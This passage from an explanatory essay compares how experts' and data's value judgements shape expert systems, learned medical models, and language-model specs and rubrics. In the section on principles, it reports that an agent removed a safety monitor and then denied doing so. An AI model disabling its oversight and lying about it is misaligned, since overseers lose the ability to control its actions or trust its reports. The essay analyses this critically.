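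The other reason is that doctors in different places understood the same terms differently, which Hasman warns could make the program dangerous. If doctors in Leeds call pain "severe" only when the patient can't lie still, and doctors elsewhere use the word for anyone who looks unhappy, the program will apply Leeds probabilities to a different finding. The original group had carefully checked its terms, but a new hospital had to train its own staff to use them. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993) describes difficulties in seven health districts of north-west England, which began trying the program in 1987 after good reports from elsewhere.

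A hand-built system can have the same problem, because an expert's sense of what is common also comes from the patients they happen to see. The problem is easier to correct with records, because a hospital can count its own patients and replace the Leeds figures. An expert may not be able to say how much of a rule depends on local experience.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the soybean and Leeds comparisons, past cases corrected weaknesses in what experts said. Research on pneumonia produced the opposite result. *An Evaluation of Machine-Learning Methods for Predicting Pneumonia Mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared programs that learned from hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could use these predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home.

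*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a program in this project learned a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals had often sent patients with both straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

Asthma patients in the records really did die of pneumonia less often than other patients. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pneumonia kills 20 percent of asthma patients treated at home, 5 percent of those in intensive care, and 10 percent of everyone else. If hospitals send every asthma patient to intensive care, the records will contain no cases from which to learn the 20 percent rate. A program trained on them will correctly predict that asthma patients are less likely to die under existing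 care. But if a hospital uses that prediction to send them home, their death rate will rise from 5 to 20 percent. More records of the same kind would only make the program's estimate of the 5 percent rate more precise.

A knowledge engineer could have avoided this by asking a chest doctor whether asthma matters. The doctor would probably have said yes, and the rule would have taken minutes to write. Experts know things about treatment that aren't in the records, including why hospitals treat some patients differently.

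The project's researchers found the asthma rule because one of their methods produced rules that people could read. Their most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read this way. The researchers worried that these networks had also learned the asthma pattern, along with others nobody had noticed, so they chose a simpler, less accurate model to use with patients. They made a value judgement to accept a known loss of accuracy rather than an unknown risk, which seems sensible.

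Caruana and colleagues later built a model that was about as accurate as less readable ones but showed how much each feature contributed to a patient's predicted risk. It learned the asthma pattern and also rated patients with a history of heart disease or chest pain as lower risk, probably because they too had received faster care. Because each feature's contribution was separate, a doctor could change the one for asthma without retraining the rest of the model.

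Setting asthma's contribution to zero would make the model score asthma patients as if they didn't have asthma, which still understates their risk. To correct this, a doctor would have to choose a positive number without records of untreated patients to base it on. That number would be an expert's estimate, much like the ones in MYCIN, in a model that otherwise learned from data.

### Comparing the choices

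Both kinds of system require people to make broadly the same choices, but they make them at different points.

| Choice | Hand-built system | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Which experts to question | Which past cases to use |
| Features | The terms that appear in the rules | The items that somebody recorded for each case |
| Labels | The conclusions experts put in the rules | The outcome or expert decision that counts as correct |
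| Objective | Often mixed into the rules' numbers | A scoring formula, which may treat all errors alike |
| Omissions | Things nobody mentioned or had a term for | Things nobody recorded, or that past practice prevented |
| Visibility | Readable rules, often without reasons | Anything from readable rules to an opaque network |
| Repair | Edit a rule and rerun old cases | Edit a readable model, or change the data and retrain |

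Hand-built and learned systems are most similar in how people choose their features. Both the hand-written and the learned rules in PLANT/ds used observations that a grower could make in a field, so neither set could have identified a disease whose symptoms showed only under a microscope. Some learned systems work directly from pictures or text and need no list of features, but people may still choose their categories, as ImageNet's builders did when they took theirs from WordNet.

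Labels differ more, because an expert who writes a rule can consider what ought to happen, whereas a label usually records what did happen. Recording what happened helps when the label is a fact that nobody knew at the time, such as what a surgeon later found. It is less helpful when the label is another person's decision, because a program that learns to match those decisions will copy any unfairness in them, as the St George's program did. Even death, which seems as objective as a label can be, depends partly on doctors' earlier decisions, as the pneumonia records show.

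A learned system can make the objective easier to examine, because it can learn probabilities from records and leave the harm of missing a case to a separate formula. MYCIN's certainty factors mixed that harm with the evidence. The advantage disappears if the team chooses "percentage correct" simply because it is the usual measure. Percentage correct counts an unnecessary operation and a burst appendix as equally bad, and hardly any surgeon or patient would agree.

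Hand-built and learned systems probably need different checks for omissions. An engineer can find gaps in an expert's account by watching the expert at work and asking about unusual cases. A team that trains a system on records also needs to ask who never became a case and who received special treatment. The people who entered the data may know the answers, so a learned system needs interviews too.

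How easy a system is to read depends only partly on whether it was hand-built or learned. The learned soybean rules are as readable as the pathologists', and a hand-written list of 500 weights can be harder to follow than either. Hand-built systems are easier to repair, because an engineer can usually add an exception without finding hundreds of examples of it. Removing asthma from the records might not fix an opaque model, because the model could learn the same pattern from asthma medicines.

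### Richard Sutton's argument

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers should build methods that can discover knowledge instead of programs that contain what people have already discovered. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers first tried to program in what people knew. This helped for a while and was satisfying to do, but progress then slowed, and search and learning methods that could use much more computing power eventually did far better.

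This is a strong argument about performance. The soybean and Leeds results fit it on a small scale, and so does the fact that language models learned everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff had spent decades entering by hand. His point is about the long run, so it doesn't mean that PUFF's team should have waited for more data.

The pneumonia models look like a counterexample, since one sentence from a doctor would have improved them. Sutton could reply that they accurately predicted deaths, as the researchers had asked, and that the problem was what the researchers chose to ask. That seems right, but it limits what his argument can show about values. A chess program can improve with more computing power alone because the rules define winning, but nothing in a hospital's records defines how many unnecessary operations are acceptable to prevent one burst appendix. A stronger learner will get closer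 to whatever target people give it, so if the target is a biased panel's decisions, it will copy the bias more exactly.

Someone could extend Sutton's argument to values and say that programs should learn them from people's choices. Hand-written values have many of the faults of hand-written knowledge. Pathfinder's utilities, for example, came from one pathologist. A program that learned from thousands of patients' treatment decisions might represent their preferences better than he could.

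But choices depend on circumstances as well as preferences. If patients without sick pay often refuse surgery, a program trained on their choices could treat them as minding the risk of a burst appendix less than other people do. It might predict their choices very well, and a hospital that relied on those predictions could offer these patients fewer operations. Someone who knows about the lost wages has to decide whether to count those refusals as preferences.

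A team can accept Sutton's advice about knowledge without leaving this decision to the program. It could estimate the probabilities from as many records as it can get, and ask doctors which patients look safer than they are because of past practice. It could also ask patients how they would weigh an unnecessary operation against a missed appendicitis.

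## Written rules, rubrics and expert labels in language models

Language models learn most of what they know from huge amounts of text, much as Richard Sutton recommends, but their makers still write a lot by hand. After a model has learned to predict text, the company trains it further to behave in particular ways, which people describe in written principles, scoring criteria and labelled examples. These people face some of the same questions as MYCIN's team, such as whom to ask and which mistake is worse. The big difference is that no inference engine applies their answers to each case.

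### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is a public description of how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants its models to behave. In the 2024 draft, *LLM Specification*, OpenAI said it planned to use the spec as guidelines for researchers and data annotators, the people who write or rank sample answers for training. A model trained this way learns from how annotators applied a rule, so their understanding of the rule matters as much as its wording.

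The Spec also ranks instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every rule has an authority level. Nobody outside the company can override a hard rule, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Other rules are defaults. The model should not abuse users by default, but it should generally make fun of a user who asks it to. This is close to Doyle's method of storing a rule with its exceptions and then deciding which rule has priority.

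A rule's rank can reflect a value judgement that doesn't appear in its wording. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that in October 2026 OpenAI moved the rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the highest level to one that users can override. The practical effect may be small, but a reader who checked only the rule's text would have missed the change.

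Dozens of OpenAI employees have written parts of the Model Spec, and anyone at the company can propose changes. A group drawn from many departments approves the final version. The company also uses feedback forms, published criticism and what it calls democratic inputs, but it decides which outside suggestions to accept. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* mentions a pilot study with more than 1,000 users of an earlier version. OpenAI reports that people often reach consensus once they write a trade-off down precisely, though colleagues who chose to work at the same company may agree more easily than the public would.

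The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the rules changed because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the company also dropped most of its style rules.

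Few people would object to any of the five values, but as Mowshowitz notes, they often conflict. Suppose a user asks for help sending an angry email that they will probably regret. The Spec gives much more specific guidance here than the word "care" does. The model may raise the likely regret and help the user think it over, but it may not treat the decision it predicts they will eventually make as one they have already made.

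Examples can also settle conflicts between principles. In one from the Spec, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer provides the plan, and the disapproved one begins with ethical questions about tobacco. Someone could reasonably prefer the second answer, so choosing between them is a value judgement. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its added examples are too easy. An example can't show which principle should take priority if every principle supports the same answer.

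### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution of about 20,000 words for its language model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges outside reviewers. However, Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and the web edition (Askell and Carlsmith) lists her as the primary author. As with a system built on one expert's knowledge, this probably makes the document more coherent but gives her preferences a lot of influence.

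InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) reports that earlier versions of the constitution listed separate rules, whereas the new one explains the reason for each principle. The explanations are meant to help Claude handle situations that the authors didn't foresee. They could help just as knowing the reason for MYCIN's tetracycline rule helps a doctor spot an exception. A model could still learn the explanation and apply the principle badly.

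Anthropic asked people from different fields and traditions for feedback while writing the constitution. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes later discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. People who attended meetings in late March told Scientific American that the goal was to help refine the constitution. Anthropic says only that it hopes the conversations "might inform" the document.

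Consulting these groups brings in people an AI company would not normally employ. But as with Cooke's panels, somebody has to choose whom to invite, and here no test can show whose advice deserves more weight. If a rabbi and a Buddhist monk disagree about when a comforting lie is acceptable, Anthropic has to decide what to write. If it recorded the disagreement and the reason for its decision, other people could at least challenge that decision.

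Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the *Model Spec*'s emphasis on rules of action, and thinks the gap has widened. Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude. OpenAI phrased most of its *Model Spec* (2025) as direct instructions to the model, but says the document is mainly for people, who need a text they can use to debate what the model should do.

Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on writing model specs. They offer some of their own and describe eight open problems.

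### From a principle to an answer

MYCIN's inference engine applied its rules directly to each patient. A principle in Claude's constitution affects an answer much less directly:

1. People write the principle and explain it.
2. A Claude model uses the text to produce training material. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) lists conversations where the constitution might be relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers.
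3. Anthropic trains a newer model on this material. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss its use in both supervised learning, where a model imitates examples, and reinforcement learning, where training makes highly rated answers more likely.
4. The newer model answers a user whose question may be unlike anything in the training material.

Like encoding a law, the second step requires interpretation. When one of the Copyright Act coders used a single term for "research" and "study", a lawyer could find the decision by reading the code. But if a Claude model applies "honest" too loosely, the mistake may appear across thousands of sample conversations, none of which looks very wrong on its own.

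OpenAI gives four reasons why its models don't fully follow the Model Spec:

- The company writes the Spec up to about three months ahead of what its models do, so training may not have caught up.
- Training can accidentally teach something that contradicts the Spec.
- No training can cover every situation.
- A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

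Unlike MYCIN's engine, a language model can therefore follow an important principle in some conversations and ignore it in others. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed a week before the October update that one of its agents (a model that carries out tasks on its own) had removed a safety monitor and then denied it, even though the Spec already prohibited lying.

Companies therefore have to test whether a model follows a principle, as well as whether the principle is a good one. OpenAI's published tests try to cover as many statements in the Spec as possible, with a few examples of each. That is useful for finding frequent failures. Suppose a model breaks some principle in 2 percent of the conversations where it matters. The chance that it passes five independent test examples is

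0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90,

so the test would usually miss the problem. In a million such conversations, the model would break the principle about 20,000 times.

Failures are also harder to correct. The engineer of the telephone fever program could add an exception for young babies and know that the program would apply it to the next call. Rewriting a sentence in a constitution may change nothing until the company produces new training material and trains a model on it, and that training could affect other behaviour.

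Language models also have an advantage over expert systems. If a parent mentions a rash after antibiotics, which the fever program can't handle, a language model can recognise the problem from its training on ordinary text, and a general principle about taking care can influence its response. Companies accept less certainty about how a principle will work so that it can apply to cases nobody listed.

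OpenAI also argues that better models will still need written values. One of its rules required earlier models to show their working on hard calculations before giving an answer. Later models learned to do this through reinforcement learning, because calculations have right answers that training can reward. But on ethics, the company writes, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make", and Sutton's argument does not settle those tradeoffs either.

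### Rubrics and their points

A rubric breaks a goal that is too vague to grade, such as "act with care", into criteria that a person or another model can check, often with points for each. HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI released in 2025, uses 48,562 different criteria that 262 doctors wrote for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is its total points divided by the highest possible total.

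In an invented example, a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.4°C but looks well. Answer A only tells the parent to get urgent medical help. Answer B gives a lot of good general advice but doesn't mention urgent help.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical help | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Lists warning signs | 3 | 0 | 3 |
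| Explains how to check the temperature again | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gives advice about feeding | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 7 (47%) | 8 (53%) |

Answer B scores higher, though it could leave a seriously ill baby at home. If the doctor had given the first criterion 10 points, A would have scored 56 percent and B 44 percent. Each criterion is medically reasonable, but the mistake is in the relative points assigned to them, as can happen with MYCIN's certainty factors.

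If a company uses the rubric only as a test, the mistake makes one model look better than it should. If it uses the scores as a reward in reinforcement learning, training will make answers like B more common than answers like A. An answer that met all four criteria would outscore both, so the exact points matter less when a model can write such an answer and more when no answer can meet every criterion.

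The specialists who split evenly over penicillin in MYCIN's meningitis test faced a case like that. A rubric written by a doctor from one side might take points off for adding a second drug, while a rubric from the other side would take points off for leaving it out. A model trained on either rubric would learn that doctor's view of which risk is worse, and its score would not show that half the specialists disagreed.

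OpenAI checked the grading in HealthBench by comparing the grading model's decisions about whether answers met particular criteria with doctors' decisions. The model did better than the average doctor in five of seven subject areas. This is good evidence that a model can apply criteria about as consistently as doctors can. It doesn't show that the criteria were the right ones or were worth the right number of points, because the model and the doctors only applied the criteria and didn't evaluate them.

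The Model Spec also contains what OpenAI calls decision rubrics, which don't assign points. Under the rubric for side effects, a model should avoid irreversible actions, keep its actions proportionate and prevent bad surprises, while balancing these aims against finishing the task quickly. Leaving out points avoids false precision, but the model must then decide how much delay to accept to avoid one irreversible action. A team could use points where people have agreed on the trade-off and otherwise describe the considerations in words.

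### Who counts as an expert

A rubric or label carries more authority if an expert wrote it, so it matters how researchers use the word "expert". In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 papers about building machine-learning systems, which they found by searching titles for phrases such as "domain expert" and "human expert". They also tried "expert system" but dropped it, partly because papers about expert systems rarely mentioned human experts.

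Of the 112 papers, 51 gave no explicit definition of their experts or non-experts. Díaz and Smith could sometimes infer one from the details, but they found no obvious definition for 29 papers. The "experts in biology" in one paper were three graduate students and an undergraduate. They may have been suitable for that study, but a reader who saw only the word "expert" would probably have imagined more senior people.

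When researchers did explain why they considered someone an expert, they usually cited education or profession. They cited work experience less often, and almost none looked for expertise outside formal training and paid work. By these standards, a parent who has managed a child's epilepsy for ten years would rarely count as an expert on living with it. The migraine project shows what a team can miss when it leaves such people out.

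Experts also had little say in what the systems were for. Díaz and Smith counted 84 instances in which experts supplied data or served as a reference on an established fact or process. Experts acted as consultants or designers in only 22 instances, and as designers in only four of those. They helped to formulate the problem in just four instances. MYCIN's doctors had more influence, since Cohen helped to decide what the program was for. An expert who only labels answers has no obvious way to tell the team that it is asking the wrong question.

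The review covers machine learning in general, including systems for robots and hospital ventilators, so it can't show how AI companies choose the people who write their rubrics. Its title search also misses papers that discuss experts only in the text. Still, nearly half of the papers it found didn't define expertise, even though the subject was important enough to appear in their titles. A company could easily do better by publishing its rubric writers' training, experience and pay, and whether they could change the task.

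### Asking a language model instead of an expert

Builders can also get the knowledge itself from a language model, which can draft rules, suggest categories or turn a document such as a law into a knowledge graph within minutes. This could relieve the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, as long as someone can tell whether the drafts are right.

*Knowledge Prompting* (Koutsiana, Walker and colleagues, 2024) reports on a four-day event in August 2023 where knowledge engineers tried this. The 39 participants, 31 of them PhD students, worked in seven groups on tasks such as designing ontologies and matching categories between two ontologies. The researchers observed the groups, read their reports and interviewed 14 people afterwards.

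Participants thought the models could speed up their work, but had trouble getting consistent answers in a usable format. One complained that the same request might produce something different an hour later. Those models are now more than three years old, and newer ones are much more capable. The participants' difficulty with evaluation is likely to last longer. Several pointed out that an ontology often has no correct version to compare a draft with, so an expert has to check the draft by hand.

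Even when there is a reference to compare a model's rules with, the usual measures can miss important gaps. Suppose a model drafts 40 rules from a clinic's fever guideline, and a doctor judges 36 of them correct. The guideline contains 45 rules that the program needs.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (how much of the draft is right) | 36/40 | 90% |
| Recall (how much of the guideline it covers) | 36/45 | 80% |
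| F1 (a combined score) | 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 + 0.8) | 85% |

If the guideline doesn't mention drug reactions, a draft without them could still score 100 percent on all three measures. One participant pointed out that such measures check what is in the source text and miss what isn't. A model may also add facts from its earlier training. Given a sentence about somebody born in a certain country, it might add that the country belongs to the European Union. The addition could be useful or wrong, and a reader couldn't tell which from the source text alone.

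Another risk is that engineers rely on the model to define what the program is for. Ontology builders often begin with a list of questions the finished system should be able to answer, called competency questions. One participant admitted that people are too lazy to write these and would rather pick from a model's suggestions. This saves time, but if the suggestions don't include whether a medicine could have caused the fever, the engineer may not think to add it. An organiser at the event warned one group that biased questions would produce a biased ontology.

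Most participants had given bias little thought. Some saw it as outside their field, and an observer noted that one group hadn't discussed harms because its members assumed people were biased anyway. People are biased, but as the St George's program showed, that is a poor reason to stop checking for bias.

Checking a draft also takes more expertise than it may seem. Like the novices in the Nottingham experiments, a language model can produce a plausible knowledge base on almost any subject without real expertise. If an engineer asks why a rule uses 39°C, the model will give a fluent answer, but it may have made up that justification afterwards, as experts sometimes do. The engineer can at least check an expert's explanation by watching what the expert does with the next feverish child.

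Koutsiana and colleagues propose "KG cards", a standard way to document knowledge graphs, based on the cards that some teams already publish with their data. When an engineer uses a language model to draft a rule, the card could record the model, the source text, who checked the rule, and what they changed.
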